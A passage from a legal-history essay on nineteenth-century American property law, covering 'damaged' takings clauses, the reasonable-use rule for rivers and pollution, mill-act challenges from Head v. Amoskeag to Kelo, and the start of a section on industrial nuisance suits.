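Illinois tried to provide compensation for such losses by changing its constitution. Its 1870 convention provided that private property should not be "taken or damaged" for public use without just compensation. One delegate called this a "wild innovation", although Parliament had in 1845 ordered payment for land "injuriously affected" by railways, and some American cities already paid compensation for certain street work under statutes.

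West Virginia adopted a similar clause in 1872, and Arkansas and Pennsylvania followed in 1874. Pennsylvania's drafter took his wording from an 1851 opinion that denied payment in a street-grading case. The judge who wrote it regretted that the constitution covered property "taken" but not property "injured or destroyed". Twenty-seven states now have such a clause.

Brady read the debates at these conventions and found that delegates mostly had street grading and railroads in mind. They described houses left in midair and a Pittsburgh cathedral that its parishioners could no longer reach. A Virginia delegate argued that the losses fell mainly on people with small homes at the edges of a city, since the rich lived on streets that the city had already graded. Supporters of compensation complained that landowners were subsidizing railroads that refused to compensate them.

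Opponents replied that the clauses would stop construction. They also asked where liability would end, for instance whether a tavern could claim compensation for customers it lost to the railroad. Opponents often came from farming districts that still had no railroad, while many supporters came from cities that had plenty. Some farmers therefore opposed a measure that protected landowners, so the dispute was not simply between farmers and industry.

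The Illinois Supreme Court struggled with that question. On a single day in 1873 it issued two opinions, one allowing payment for any fall in value that a railroad caused and the other requiring a direct physical injury. It settled on a test in *Rigney v. City of Chicago* in the early 1880s. The city had built a viaduct 220 feet from a house that Michael Rigney rented out, which left only a stairway or a longer route between the house and a major street. He claimed the rent had fallen from $60 to $23 and the property's value from $5,000 to under $2,000.

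The court ruled for Rigney. To recover, an owner had to show a direct physical disturbance of a right that he enjoyed along with his property and that gave it value. He also had to show that his loss was greater than the general public's. Nearly every state with such a clause eventually adopted this test. The test seems generous as applied to Rigney, since nobody had touched his lot or even the street directly in front of it.

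Later courts made the test much stricter. Many required something to enter the land physically or to cut off a specific right, such as access to the street. Noise, vibration and smoke usually did not count. In a 1913 Washington case, trains fifty feet away filled a house with so much smoke that it discolored clothes and furniture, but the owner lost. Courts in California and, in some later cases, Washington were more generous to owners. Brady concludes that the clauses now add little to ordinary takings law, and that courts defeated much of what the drafters intended.

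Her conclusion compares the clauses mainly with modern takings law, but they departed further from the law of 1850. In some states, owners beside a regraded street or a new embankment had no right to payment until the constitution changed, and delegates complained about these losses most. In those states, an owner like Callender could then make the city pay for cutting off his house, but he still could not stop the work.

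## The reasonable-use rule for rivers since 1844

Like a householder beside a regraded street, a mill owner who lost water to an upstream neighbor bore the loss himself if the law considered the neighbor's conduct proper. Story and Kent wrote in the 1820s that riparian owners must use a stream reasonably, but neither explained how a jury should recognize an unreasonable use. Courts worked this out case by case, first for water power and then for waste.

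### How much of the river the first dam could take

In 1844 the Massachusetts court decided a dispute between the owners of two mills about a quarter of a mile apart on the Charles River in Medway. According to the trial report in OpenJurist, William Cary and four others owned both mills and the land between them until 1833. Whenever the lower dam backed water up to the larger upper mill, a workman walked down and opened a gate to let it out.

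The partners sold the upper mill in 1833, and Cary bought it in 1837. The river carried away the lower dam the same year. Daniels, who by then owned the lower mill, built a new dam 750 feet farther downstream in 1838, and Cary sued him. The jury awarded Cary $300 because the new dam obstructed his mill more than the old dam had even with its gate shut. It added $100 because he could no longer relieve his mill by opening that gate.

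In *Cary v. Daniels*, Shaw let only the $300 stand. While the same people owned both mills, they could favor either one, so their habit of opening the gate gave the upper mill no right against the lower one. Daniels could also move his dam, provided it used no more of the river's fall than before. But he had to pay for building it higher and backing water onto wheels that were already there.

Cary had asked for much more, claiming that the river below his mill should run as low as it naturally would without a dam. Shaw rejected this natural-flow argument and held that whoever bought the upper mill took the river as the existing lower dam had left it.

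Shaw then stated a general rule that each riparian owner could use the stream as far as the use was reasonable, consistent with similar use by the others, and "conformable to the usages and wants of the community". This made local needs part of the test, which they had not been under the natural-flow rule. He also wanted courts to consider improvements in hydraulic works, so an owner's fair share could grow as engineers learned to build larger dams and better wheels.

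Abrams (2015), in *Water Law Transitions*, describes reasonable use as a doctrine that American courts pioneered to sustain industries dependent on water. Shaw openly treats mill power as a public benefit, which supports this view. The result in *Cary* supports it less well, because the party that had built the newer and higher dam lost.

Shaw's exception for a river's fall could matter more than the rule itself. If a river drops too gently to power two mills, the first owner to build may keep his dam, even if it leaves the upstream neighbor with no usable fall. Shaw called the neighbor's loss *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal wrong.

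Suppose a brook carrying 40 cubic feet per second drops 22 feet across two properties, 11 feet on each. Each owner could develop 50 gross horsepower. If the lower owner builds first and raises a 20-foot dam, he gets about 91 horsepower, and the upper owner is left with 2 feet of fall, enough for about 9. Under the mill act, the lower owner must pay for the ground he floods, but not for the 41 horsepower the upper owner can no longer develop. An owner with enough money to build early and high could thus take most of a stream's power.

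This had two limits. First, the dam itself had to be a reasonable use of the stream, though a company with large machinery could cite the community's wants and the progress of engineering to justify its dam. Second, the owner had a prior claim only to the power he actually used. If the first dam in the example were only 12 feet high, the upper owner could build on the remaining 10 feet, and the lower owner could not later raise his dam to take them.

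Shaw compared the first mill owner to a driver whose carriage occupies part of a street, so nobody else can use that spot at the same time. The comparison is weak, because a carriage soon moves on and a dam may stand for a century. His court nevertheless kept the exception, saying in *Gould v. Boston Duck Co.* (1859) that among owners with equal rights to the same power, "the first in time is the first in right".

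### What a jury considered

Courts used a more flexible test when the dispute concerned the timing or amount of water. In *Pitts v. Lancaster Mills* (1847), Shaw wrote that reasonable use depended on circumstances such as previous usage, the state of manufacturing, and the stream's width, depth, volume, and fall. In *Thurber v. Martin* (1854), he approved a trial judge's similar instructions and also mentioned the speed of the current. Other courts considered the number of owners and their needs, the kind of business, and how much harm the use did and for how long.

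Suppose, for example, that the same brook drives two mills, each with 11 feet of fall. The upper mill is a cotton factory that works from six in the morning to six in the evening. Its owner shuts the gates at night and uses the stored water by day, which raises his power from 50 to 100 horsepower. The lower mill grinds grain during the same hours with a wheel that can use only 40 cubic feet per second.

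If the water reached the lower mill at once, the miller would lose nothing, since he does not grind at night. But if it takes three hours to arrive, his wheel has water from nine in the morning to nine in the evening and stands idle for the first quarter of his working day. He could change his hours or store part of the evening's water for the next morning. One foot of depth in a ten-acre pond would hold enough.

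| Consideration | Helps the factory | Helps the gristmill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stream | The brook cannot drive an ordinary factory without storage | The factory is far too large for the brook |
| Custom | Mills there have long closed their gates at night | Mills there have always let the water run |
| Type of business | The lower mill can easily change its hours | The lower mill has to run day and night |
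| Extent of harm | Grinding starts three hours late | Half the day's grinding is lost |
| Duration | A few days in a drought | Every working day |

The factory would probably win on these facts because it needs the storage and the miller can avoid most of the harm. The miller would receive nothing for the idle hours or for the cost of a larger pond. If the factory held the water all day and released it at night, when nobody downstream could use it, a court would probably find the use unreasonable.

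In *Clapp v. Herrick* (1880), Gray held that a mill owner was liable for damage to land downstream if he held back or released more water than the reasonable operation of his mill required. The Massachusetts mill acts did not protect the mill owner in such cases, so the landowner could bring an ordinary lawsuit.

The test let a jury consider almost anything relevant but did not rank the factors. In the example, a jury might give more weight to the miller's lost mornings than to the factory's need for storage. Neither owner could be sure of his rights before trial, which made it harder to agree on a price for them. A large company could bear that risk more easily than a country miller could.

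### Waste in the water

The strict natural-flow rule entitled an owner to clean water as well as a full supply, but nearly every mill dirtied the water a little. The Vermont Supreme Court applied the reasonable-use rule to pollution in *Snow v. Parsons* (1856).

William Snow owned a sawmill in West Dover. A tannery a mile and three quarters upstream had its vats over the water and dropped spent bark into the stream. After Gideon and John Parsons bought the tannery in 1849, it used more bark, and the waste collected in Snow's pond and repeatedly stopped his cast-iron wheel. An earlier wheel at the mill had let bark pass, and Snow could have altered the new one cheaply. A referee, a private person whom the court appointed to hear the evidence, put Snow's loss at $40.

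The tanners offered to prove that Vermont tanneries had always discharged their bark this way, that mill owners had never objected, and that no tannery could make a profit otherwise. The referee excluded this evidence, and the county court ruled for Snow. Chief Justice Redfield reversed the decision and sent the case back for a finding of fact on whether the tannery's use was reasonable.

Redfield thought the law already allowed some waste, such as dyes, soap and a certain amount of sawdust. A discharge that seriously impaired use of the stream below was lawful only if the stream could not be put to any beneficial use without it. But people who share air and water "must submit to small inconveniences to afford a disproportionate advantage to others". He thought that if every tannery discharged its bark and nobody objected, the custom would have almost the force of law.

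His rule left no middle course. If the discharge was unreasonable, the tanners owed Snow for all his losses, even though a different wheel would have avoided them. If it was reasonable, Snow got nothing and probably had to change his wheel. Changing the wheel may well have been the cheapest solution, but that does not explain why Snow should have paid the $40 for it when a tannery with a "disproportionate advantage" could presumably have afforded to.

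The evidence of custom was also weaker than Redfield suggested. Mill owners may have kept quiet because they accepted the bark, or because suing cost more than clearing it from their wheels.

Paavola (2002) argues in *Water Quality as Property* that the law discouraged owners from enforcing their rights to clean water. Suppose a tannery costs each of ten mills $40, and a lawsuit would cost $100 in fees and lost time. The mills together lose $400, but no single owner gains by suing for $40. If one owner sued and stopped the discharge, the other nine would benefit without paying. The reasonable-use test further discouraged suits, because an owner might spend the $100 and then learn that the harm was lawful.

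Paavola thinks the law changed as it did largely because people could influence its rules according to their ability and willingness to pay. *Snow* fits his account well. The tanners took a $40 judgment to the state's highest court, probably because they expected to go on discharging bark and wanted a ruling that would protect them. Snow had little at stake beyond one sawmill. Paavola also thinks judges followed prevailing social values, which at first favored development.

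Tanneries, mines, sawmills and textile mills were the main polluters in the reported cases until the last quarter of the century, when city sewage overtook them, according to Paavola's *Interstate Water Pollution*. William Merrifield had works on Mill Brook, a small stream through Worcester, Massachusetts. In 1850 the city built a drain that emptied into the brook just upstream of his works, and it later connected more streets to the drain. Merrifield sued because the water was no longer fit for the uses he had made of it.

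In *Merrifield v. City of Worcester* (1872), Wells held that a riparian owner's right to pure water had to yield to reasonable use by people upstream. Farms, houses and streets would unavoidably dirty a stream, and the stream would get dirtier as a town grew. Wells thought a brook in a city like Worcester might lose all value except for drainage and power without anyone having done anything wrong, and that its owners would then have no remedy.

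Merrifield also could not sue over the city's decision to build sewers or over harm that unavoidably followed from it. He could recover only if the city had built the sewers badly, managed them carelessly or used them unreasonably. He also had to show that this fault, rather than the general growth of the town, had caused his loss. The court sent these questions to assessors, so he might still receive some payment.

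Such proof must have been difficult with dozens of sources on one brook. The city had little reason to treat its sewage unless a court considered it negligent not to. *Harrington v. City of Worcester*, a later suit over the same brook, records that the city did not try to purify its sewage before 1886, when the legislature intervened.

Some courts were much stricter. In *The City of Kewanee v. Robert Otley et al.* (1903), the Illinois Supreme Court treated the flow of an unpolluted stream as part of the landowner's property. It held that polluting the stream was a taking that required compensation, and that a court could order an upstream owner to stop if he made the water unfit for any proper use. Paavola argues that the rules generally tightened around that time, as judges became more critical of big business. By contrast, the Pennsylvania court had ruled for a coal mine in *Pennsylvania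 Coal v. Sanderson* (1886).

### Buying the Merrimack

Large companies could buy the land that controlled a river instead of relying on juries to decide what share of the water was reasonable. The textile manufacturers of Lowell and Lawrence, Massachusetts, did this on the Merrimack River, which rises in New Hampshire. According to the New England Historical Society's *The Winnipesaukee Water War and the 1859 Fight for NH Property Rights*, the investors known as the Boston Associates controlled 45 miles of the river by 1850.

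In the 1840s, the Lowell and Lawrence mills jointly bought rights to the waters of Lake Winnipesaukee and other New Hampshire lakes. They held the Winnipesaukee rights through the Lake Company. The reasonable-use rule did not entitle a downstream mill to make people at a distant lake store water for it. Buying the lake's outlet allowed the companies to hold back water in wet months and release it in dry ones.

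Lake Winnipesaukee covers about 70 square miles, so one foot of its depth holds nearly 2 billion cubic feet of water. That would add 1,000 cubic feet per second to the Merrimack for more than three weeks. The extra flow would produce about 3,400 gross horsepower over a 30-foot fall, roughly what Lowell had.

In *Nature Incorporated* (1991), the historian Theodore Steinberg describes how these companies used both purchase and law to turn the river's water into a commodity they could measure, store and sell. The distinction between purchase and law matters for deciding whether the law subsidized industry, because someone selling a dam site or the right to flood a shoreline could refuse or ask for more. New Hampshire no longer had a mill act, so the companies could not flood a farm there without its owner's consent.

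Purchase did not satisfy everyone. The New England Historical Society writes that the Lake Company's dam at Lake Village had damaged farms and businesses around the lake. In 1859 a group of New Hampshire men attacked the dam with axes and iron rods. They were trying to use the old remedy of removing a nuisance themselves. Whether they had any right to do so would have depended on what the company had bought and whether it had flooded more than its purchases allowed.

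People who owned no land or water rights had nothing to sell. Fishermen caught an estimated 830,000 shad in the Merrimack in 1789 and none in 1888, after dams and canals had blocked the river. Neither a purchase from riparian owners nor a reasonable-use lawsuit between them would have compensated the fishermen. In *State v. George C. Stafford & Sons, Inc.*, however, Kenison (1954) called it well settled under New Hampshire law that the state held the lakes in trust for public use.

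### From lawsuits to permits

Reasonable use eventually became the working rule throughout the eastern states, but parts of the natural-flow rule survived. Story himself held in *Webb v. Portland Manufacturing Co.* (1838) that an owner could sue over a violation of his water rights without proving any perceptible damage. He reasoned that otherwise the wrongdoer might continue long enough to gain a right by prescription. Many courts also still required owners to use the water only on land along the stream and not carry it into another watershed.

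Such limits could still defeat a useful project more than a century later. In a 1969 case, Maine's highest court stopped a college from discharging treated sewage into a stream because the college was not a riparian owner, even though it had a license for the discharge.

Western states mostly chose prior use instead. In *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855), as Waters and Spitzig explain, California's highest court protected a canal owner who had diverted a stream to distant gold miners. A miner who later began work beside the stream claimed its natural flow and lost. Neither man owned the land, so a rule based on riparian ownership offered little help. By 2018, nine western states relied on prior use and ten states combined it with riparian rights.

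The eastern test has a standard modern form in section 850A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 1979. Under that section, courts should consider the purpose of a use, its suitability to the stream, its economic and social value, and the harm it causes. They should also consider whether either party could avoid the harm by adjusting its use, and whether the use threatens existing investments.

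Shaw and Redfield would have recognized most of this list. The *Restatement* adds one consideration that their opinions largely lacked, which is whether it is just to make the user who causes the harm bear the loss. A court could therefore accept that a tannery was valuable and still make its owner pay for stopping another user's wheel.

Lawsuits of this kind now decide only part of what happens on eastern rivers, because federal and state permits have controlled the discharge of waste since the early 1970s. In Missouri, for example, an owner still has a common-law right to water in its natural purity, subject to reasonable use by others. *Pollution*, a section of a guide to the state's law, notes that breaking the clean-water statute counts as initial evidence of pollution in such a case. Someone in Snow's position can therefore rely on a public standard as well as on arguments about what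 tanners usually do.

Permits also control much of the water that people take out. Waters and Spitzig call this system "regulated riparianism" and report that almost all riparian states had adopted some form of it by 2018. It remains the general pattern in 2026. A state agency decides in advance whether a proposed use is reasonable and grants licenses for a limited time. It can consider the public benefit and the effect on existing users, and it can reallocate the water later. Droughts and growing demand have encouraged states to adopt this system, because a court can usually act only after neighbors have begun to run short.

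Permit rules vary by state. Massachusetts requires permits for large new withdrawals, and many states exempt uses that do not divert or remove water. Wagner (2019), in *U.S. Fresh Water Law & Governance in the Anthropocene*, criticizes riparian rights as a basis for managing water in Vermont, where *Martin* and *Snow* arose. Where no permit rule applies, owners who disagree over a stream may still have to ask a court which of their uses is reasonable.

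## Constitutional challenges to the mill acts since 1855

Farmers whose meadows lay under mill ponds complained that the state had given part of their property to someone else. Some landowners argued that their state constitutions forbade this even if the mill owner paid. Courts in Georgia, Vermont and Michigan agreed in the 1870s, which restored landowners' power to refuse the flooding. Other courts upheld the mill acts, and in 1885 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld New Hampshire's act without deciding whether a private factory was a public use.

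### From A to B

State constitutions generally let the government take private property for public use if it paid compensation. Most American lawyers concluded that the government could not take property for private use at all. The usual example, which Claeys quotes from Kent's *Commentaries*, was a law that takes the property of A and gives it to B. Kent thought such a law void. A mill act looked rather like such a law, with the farmer as A and the mill owner as B, although B had to pay.

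The answer depended on what "public use" meant. Under the narrow reading, which James Newman had urged against the Boston mill company, the public must have a legal right to use the property afterward. Under the broad reading, which Justice Putnam adopted in that case, a public benefit is enough. A gristmill that must grind for every customer at a fixed toll satisfies both readings, but a cotton factory satisfies only the broad one.

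Almost any business qualified under the broad reading, as Putnam's argument about jobs had shown. A legislature might satisfy the narrow reading with a formality, by adding a duty to serve customers to its mill act.

### Doubts in Maine and Alabama

The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine's *Jordan v. Woodward* (1855) concerned a dam at Ellsworth that powered several sawmills. Melvin owned the land under the western side of the pond. He and the owner of the mill on that side began sinking piers for a boom, a floating barrier that holds logs, which would have enclosed water where the other mill owners kept their logs. The other owners asked for an injunction, arguing that the mill act gave them the use of the whole pond and the ground beneath it. Justice Rice refused because the act let them raise the water but gave them no right to the land, so Melvin could still build on the ground they had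 flooded.

Rice favored the narrow reading because he was unwilling to extend an act that already pushed eminent domain "to the very verge of constitutional inhibition". Like Parker in Massachusetts, he thought the act had outlived the scarcity of mills that once justified it. In his view, a mill in 1855 served the public only as a smithy, a grocery or an inn did. He said he might have doubted the act's validity if the question had been new. But he treated it as settled law because Maine had lived with it for so long, so landowners still could not refuse to have their land flooded.

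In *Sadler v. Langham* (1859), the Alabama Supreme Court held that a legislature could not take property for private use, with or without compensation. A Pennsylvania judge had suggested that it could, because constitutions restricted only takings for public use. Justice Stone replied that this reasoning would also let the legislature take a man's land for his neighbor and pay him nothing, since the takings clause's promise of compensation would not cover private takings either.

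Stone also held that judges must decide whether a use was public, because otherwise the legislature would set the limits of its own power. But once a use qualified, the legislature alone could decide whether the taking was worthwhile. Stone accepted public gristmills, but Alabama's statute was worded so generally that it also covered private purposes. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Great Falls Manufacturing Co. v. Fernald* (1867), the Alabama judges struck down the whole provision because they could not separate its valid uses from the invalid ones. In 1875 the Alabama Supreme Court wrote that the only possible defense of the state's mill statutes was every citizen's right to have his grain ground.

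### New Hampshire's case for factories

*Fernald*, however, upheld an 1862 act that allowed such flooding. The Great Falls company made cotton and woolen goods on the Salmon Falls River, and its dam flooded a small piece of land that Fernald claimed. The act let the company pay assessed damages and keep the land flooded forever. Chief Justice Perley adopted the broad reading, because he thought eminent domain extended to anything of general public utility and did not require an emergency.

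Perley relied partly on history. New Hampshire had a mill act from 1718 to 1792, and he could find only two purposes for which the government had taken land before the constitution of 1792, highways and mills. He inferred that the people who adopted that constitution regarded mills as a proper reason to take land. The legislature repealed the act in 1792, but Perley thought this showed only that it no longer considered such a general power wise. It had since granted similar powers to particular companies.

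He also argued from the state's economy. New Hampshire's soil and climate kept its farmers from competing with the West in crops that traveled well, so they needed nearby customers for their other crops. Factories, which needed water power, brought those customers, along with jobs and a demand for timber. This is a better argument than the general claim that industry is useful, because it explains how farmers gained from someone else's mill. But a farmer two miles away gained just as much as Fernald without having his land flooded.

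### Vermont and Michigan give back the right to refuse

Vermont had no general mill act until 1866. The Vermont Supreme Court struck down the new law in *Tyler v. Beacher* (1871), a dispute over a gristmill, the kind of mill that was easiest to defend. J. Porter Tyler wanted to raise the water in Island Pond, and commissioners found his mill of undoubted public benefit. Judge Wheeler pointed out that the law fixed a miller's toll but did not require him to accept anyone's grain. Tyler's right to flood would also pass to his heirs and buyers forever, and nothing required them to keep a gristmill there. The public would benefit only because Tyler might put the land to better use than its owners did.

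Wheeler distinguished Massachusetts because its mill act was older than its constitution, which protected property "according to standing laws". He distinguished the southern cases that had upheld mill acts because those states required the mills to serve everyone. In Kentucky, a miller who did not keep his mill in repair for the public lost the land he had taken. On this reasoning, Vermont might have saved its act by requiring Tyler to grind for everyone. Georgia's highest court was stricter. In *Loughbridge v. Harris* (1871), it rejected a taking for mills even though the state regulated their tolls and the order in which they served customers.

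The Michigan Supreme Court's *Ryerson v. Brown* (1877) contains the most thorough argument against the acts. Michigan let the owner of any water-powered factory flood a neighbor's land if a jury or commissioners found the use public. Chief Justice Thomas Cooley objected that every lawful business benefits the public incidentally. A Michigan flour mill, he argued, might grind only Wisconsin wheat and sell all the flour in Europe. A shoemaker or a grocer would then do more for local people, yet nobody thought that either could force a neighbor to sell him a building site.

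Cooley relied partly on the narrow reading, but he also allowed that incidental benefits might sometimes justify eminent domain, though only if the project was impossible without it. A railroad cannot go around every unwilling owner, whereas no landowner could prevent a machine shop from opening, because the shop could use steam. Choosing between steam and water was a question of cost and convenience, and Cooley noted that many good mill sites in Michigan stood idle because nobody wanted the power.

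Steam power also limited what a landowner could demand, because a factory would not pay more to flood a meadow than it saved by using water instead of steam.

Cooley also thought an owner might have good reasons to refuse. In flat country, a mill pond could bring sickness, and a court might condemn land for a dam and later order the dam removed as a public nuisance. In his view, even an unreasonable owner deserved protection, because "half the value of free institutions" lay in letting people act within their rights without explaining themselves.

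Justice Campbell agreed that the act was invalid and recounted the history of an earlier one. Michigan's territorial government had passed a mill act in 1824, when settlers needed mills to survive and could not have afforded to haul steam machinery over the local roads, and had repealed it in 1828. The Michigan judges treated the repeal as evidence that the necessity had passed, and with it the justification for taking land, whereas Perley had treated New Hampshire's repeal as a change of policy that left the legislature's power intact.

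### Head v. Amoskeag

In 1868, New Hampshire passed its first general mill act since 1792, under the title "An Act for the Encouragement of Manufactures". It applied to any non-navigable stream, did not require a mill to serve the public, and let existing mills keep their protection. If a mill owner and a flooded landowner could not settle within thirty days, either could go to court. A committee of three, or a jury if either side wanted one, decided whether the flooding was of "public use or benefit" and necessary for the mill. It then estimated the damage, and the court added 50 percent. The mill owner acquired no right to flood until he had paid.

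The Amoskeag Manufacturing Company owned both banks of the Merrimack at Amoskeag Falls, where it had spent several million dollars on mills and canals. Its dam flooded land owned by a man named Head. The company's charter gave it no right to flood the land, so it petitioned under the mill act. Head argued at every stage that the state was taking his land for a private use. In *Amoskeag Manufacturing Co. v. Head*, the New Hampshire Supreme Court treated the question as already decided in *Fernald*. One judge called the facts a strong case of public use, provided the term was broad enough to cover private manufacturers.

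The company had to pay Head $572.43, including interest and the extra 50 percent, for the permanent right to flood his land. The jury's estimate of the damage was therefore no more than about $382.

Head appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which could hear only his federal claim. He argued that taking land for a private use always violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. Justice Horace Gray, writing for a unanimous court in January 1885, began by surveying state law. His notes list mill acts in twenty-nine states, though Maryland and Georgia had repealed theirs. He reported that no court had held such an act invalid before 1870, and that only the courts of Georgia, Vermont and Michigan had done so since. He treated the Alabama court's 1859 opinion as dicta, whereas Perley had read it as striking down the statute.

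Gray then declined to say whether manufacturing was a public use, calling the question "so important and far reaching" that the Court should not decide it unless a case required it to. He upheld the act on Shaw's theory that a mill act regulates the rights of owners along a stream. When several people have a common interest in property that they cannot fully enjoy as things stand, the law may require some of them to yield to the others in return for compensation.

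Gray gave several examples. A court can divide or sell land that two people own jointly, even if one objects. Most of the owners of a swamp can drain the whole tract and charge everyone a share of the cost. If the part-owners of a ship disagree, the majority may send it to sea after giving the others security for its return. Gray thought the case for mills was even stronger, because an owner often could not use water power without flooding land upstream.

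The examples do not fit Head's case very well. Joint owners of land or a ship share one piece of property, whereas Head had his own land. Draining a swamp leaves every owner with drier ground, but the company's dam flooded Head's land. Head and the company shared only the river, and under Gray's theory, as under Shaw's, an owner with no usable fall to dam gains little.

Gray wrote that he knew of no case that had considered and rejected this theory. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *Todd v. Austin* (1867) had come close, saying that states everywhere justified flowage laws by the government's power to take property. New Hampshire's judges had also relied on eminent domain. In the state's *Amoskeag* case, one of them noted that Massachusetts upheld its acts on a different ground and denied that the use was public. Gray therefore upheld New Hampshire's law on a theory that the state's own courts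 had not used.

Gray had good practical reasons not to decide whether factories were a public use. A ruling that they were not would have endangered dams in much of the country, and the opposite ruling might have let a state take land for almost any business. Gray also distinguished *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.*, because New Hampshire's law provided compensation to people whose land the mills flooded.

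The decision settled only the federal question, so state courts could still apply their own constitutions more strictly. In 1903 the Vermont Supreme Court repeated that an owner's obstinacy was no reason to give his land to someone who would use it better. By contrast, the New Hampshire Supreme Court treated the validity of its state's flowage law as settled in *McMillan v. Noyes* (1909).

### Two dams on the Chicopee

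The Massachusetts mill act reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Otis v. Ludlow* (1906). The Ludlow company began a dam across the Chicopee River in August 1899. A year later the Otis company, which already had a mill upstream, began another dam on its own land between that mill and Ludlow's dam. Otis finished first, but Ludlow's dam threatened to back up the water and make Otis's new dam nearly or completely useless. The Massachusetts court gave priority to the owner who began building first, provided he finished within a reasonable time. Otis sought an injunction, arguing that the act did not guarantee adequate payment.

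Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the act. He accepted the state court's view, which had also been Shaw's, that a dam owner gained no title to the land he flooded. Ludlow had to pay only for physical harm, so the law could offer somewhat simpler safeguards than if it had transferred the land. If other remedies failed, a court could order the dam removed. Holmes was also reluctant to use the Fourteenth Amendment to overturn a rule that Massachusetts had followed for so long.

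Holmes was troubled that a company could spend money on a dam without knowing that a rival had already begun one, and then receive nothing when the rival's water covered it. He thought that Otis might be entitled to compensation even though it had started too late to stop Ludlow. The Massachusetts courts had not yet decided this, so he left Otis free to raise the constitutional question again if they denied it compensation.

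### Ditches and mines in the West

Western farmers and miners wanted laws like the mill acts for ditches. Brady's *Debates Over “Public Use” in the State Constitutional Conventions* (2025) traces how several states wrote such provisions into their constitutions. The first clauses banned takings for private use, though Alabama's, in 1861, made a few exceptions, chiefly for rights of way. Other states then added more exceptions. In New York's convention of 1867–68, supporters of a clause for farm drains compared it to the mill acts and said it was no more dangerous. New York's voters rejected that constitution, but Illinois adopted a similar clause in 1870. Colorado went further in 1876, allowing private takings for reservoirs and ditches that served farms, mines and mills.

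Brady compares two conventions. In California in 1878, a farmer named John Hitchcock complained that one owner could block the drainage of 10,000 or 15,000 acres of flooded land. Opponents answered that a big water company could not have drafted a better clause for itself, and the convention voted the clause down. In Idaho, the 1889 debate on the subject fills about a hundred printed pages. One opponent insisted that nobody could make him sell land worth $50, even for $500. Others said people might as well leave the territory if they could not bring water across a neighbor's farm. Idaho adopted the broadest clause of all, covering any use necessary to "the complete development of the material resources of the state".

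Both sides in Idaho claimed to be helping the poor. One side argued that small farmers might lose land to corporations under such a clause, and the other that large landholders would have too much power over them without it. Mill acts could also help or hurt the poor, depending on whether a builder of modest means faced a large landowner or a textile company faced a small farmer.

In *Clark v. Nash* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a farmer to widen an irrigation ditch across his neighbor's land to bring water to his own. A Utah statute authorized the taking, although Utah's convention had dropped a private-use clause ten years earlier. Justice Peckham upheld it because the farmer's land would otherwise have been worthless. The ruling was narrow. According to Brady, Peckham emphasized the dry climate and refused to approve every taking that might develop a state's resources.

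Nevada's highest court had drawn a similar line in 1876. It allowed a taking for a mine, citing the mill acts as evidence for a broad reading of public use, but distinguished mines from hotels and theaters. A mine has to be where the ore is, so a landowner in the way can stop it, whereas someone who wants to build a theater can usually buy another lot.

### Kelo v. New London

A century after *Clark*, the Court approved a much larger transfer in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). The drug company Pfizer had agreed to build its headquarters in New London, Connecticut, and the city planned to redevelop ninety acres nearby. Susette Kelo and several neighbors refused to sell their lots, so the city's development corporation went to court to take them. It intended to lease land in the area to a private developer for ninety-nine years at $1 a year. As Claeys recounts, the city expected new jobs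 and more tax revenue.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a public use. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on a century of decisions, including *Clark* and a 1954 case that allowed the clearance of a poor neighborhood in Washington, D.C. He also considered the narrow reading impractical, because if the public must be able to use the property, a court has to decide how many people need access and at what price. He saw no principled way to separate economic development from the other public purposes that earlier cases had accepted.

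These are serious arguments, because judges are not well placed to predict which projects will help a city, and one unwilling owner can sometimes block a plan that needs many adjoining lots. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, stressed that the city had a comprehensive plan before it chose a developer, and that nobody had shown favoritism. The decision also left the states free to set stricter limits, and forty-seven later passed laws against the abuse of eminent domain.

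Stevens's claim that many state courts began with the narrow reading and gradually abandoned it is less convincing for mills. Massachusetts and New Hampshire had approved takings for factories before Vermont and Michigan rejected them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the nineteenth-century cases showed at most a deep conflict, which describes the mill cases better. He would have allowed a taking only if the government or the public had a right to use the property. In another dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained that the majority had removed the words "for public use" from the Constitution.

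Brady finds that the convention records don't clearly support either reading. Colorado, California and Idaho reached different answers within fifteen years, and many delegates were unsure whether the federal Constitution limited them. She sees in the debates a possible middle course, in which a state could take land for a private project that benefits the public, but only if the project needs that land. She considers this more useful as guidance for state courts interpreting their own constitutions than as proof that *Kelo* was wrong.

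The mill cases show how hard it is to decide what counts as need. The Amoskeag dam would probably pass Nevada's 1876 test, because a waterfall, like a vein of ore, cannot be moved. It would fail Cooley's test in *Ryerson*, because the company could have burned coal instead. Delegates had the same problem, and Colorado's delegates dropped the word "necessary" from their clause.

Claeys argues more boldly that *Head* concerned mutual advantage, not eminent domain, and therefore gives *Kelo* no support. The Court applied the same reasoning to a New Jersey law on draining swamps later in 1885 and to an Indiana law against wasting oil and gas in 1900. In each case, as he sees it, the law benefited all the owners who shared a resource. The Fort Trumbull homeowners shared no such resource with the developer. The city could also have built around them, as it did around a well-connected social club.

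Claeys is right that *Head* did not endorse the broad reading of public use, since Gray expressly avoided the question. His claim that the act made Head a partner in the project is harder to accept. He points to the extra 50 percent, but that bonus came to at most $191. It depended on the damage to Head's land and would have been the same whether the added water power earned the company $1,000 or $100,000. Gray mentioned the bonus in reciting the facts but did not rely on it in his reasoning. He required only full compensation, and quoted with approval Massachusetts opinions under which a landowner received no more than his actual loss.

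Claeys wants the Supreme Court to limit or overrule the decisions that led to *Kelo*. In 2025 the Court declined to hear a case asking it to reconsider *Kelo*. Homeowners in Kelo's position now depend mainly on laws their states passed after 2005 and on state courts, some of which have since read "public use" more narrowly than Stevens did.

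## Lawsuits over industrial pollution, 1840 to 1865

People living beside a slaughterhouse or a forge could sue under the ordinary law of nuisance, usually without having to challenge a statute as landowners who opposed the mill acts did. Between 1840 and 1865, courts gave the neighbors of slaughterhouses most of what they asked for and the neighbors of forges very little. Courts also began to withdraw an older remedy, the right of any member of the public to tear down a public nuisance without a lawsuit.

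### Forty-six reported cases

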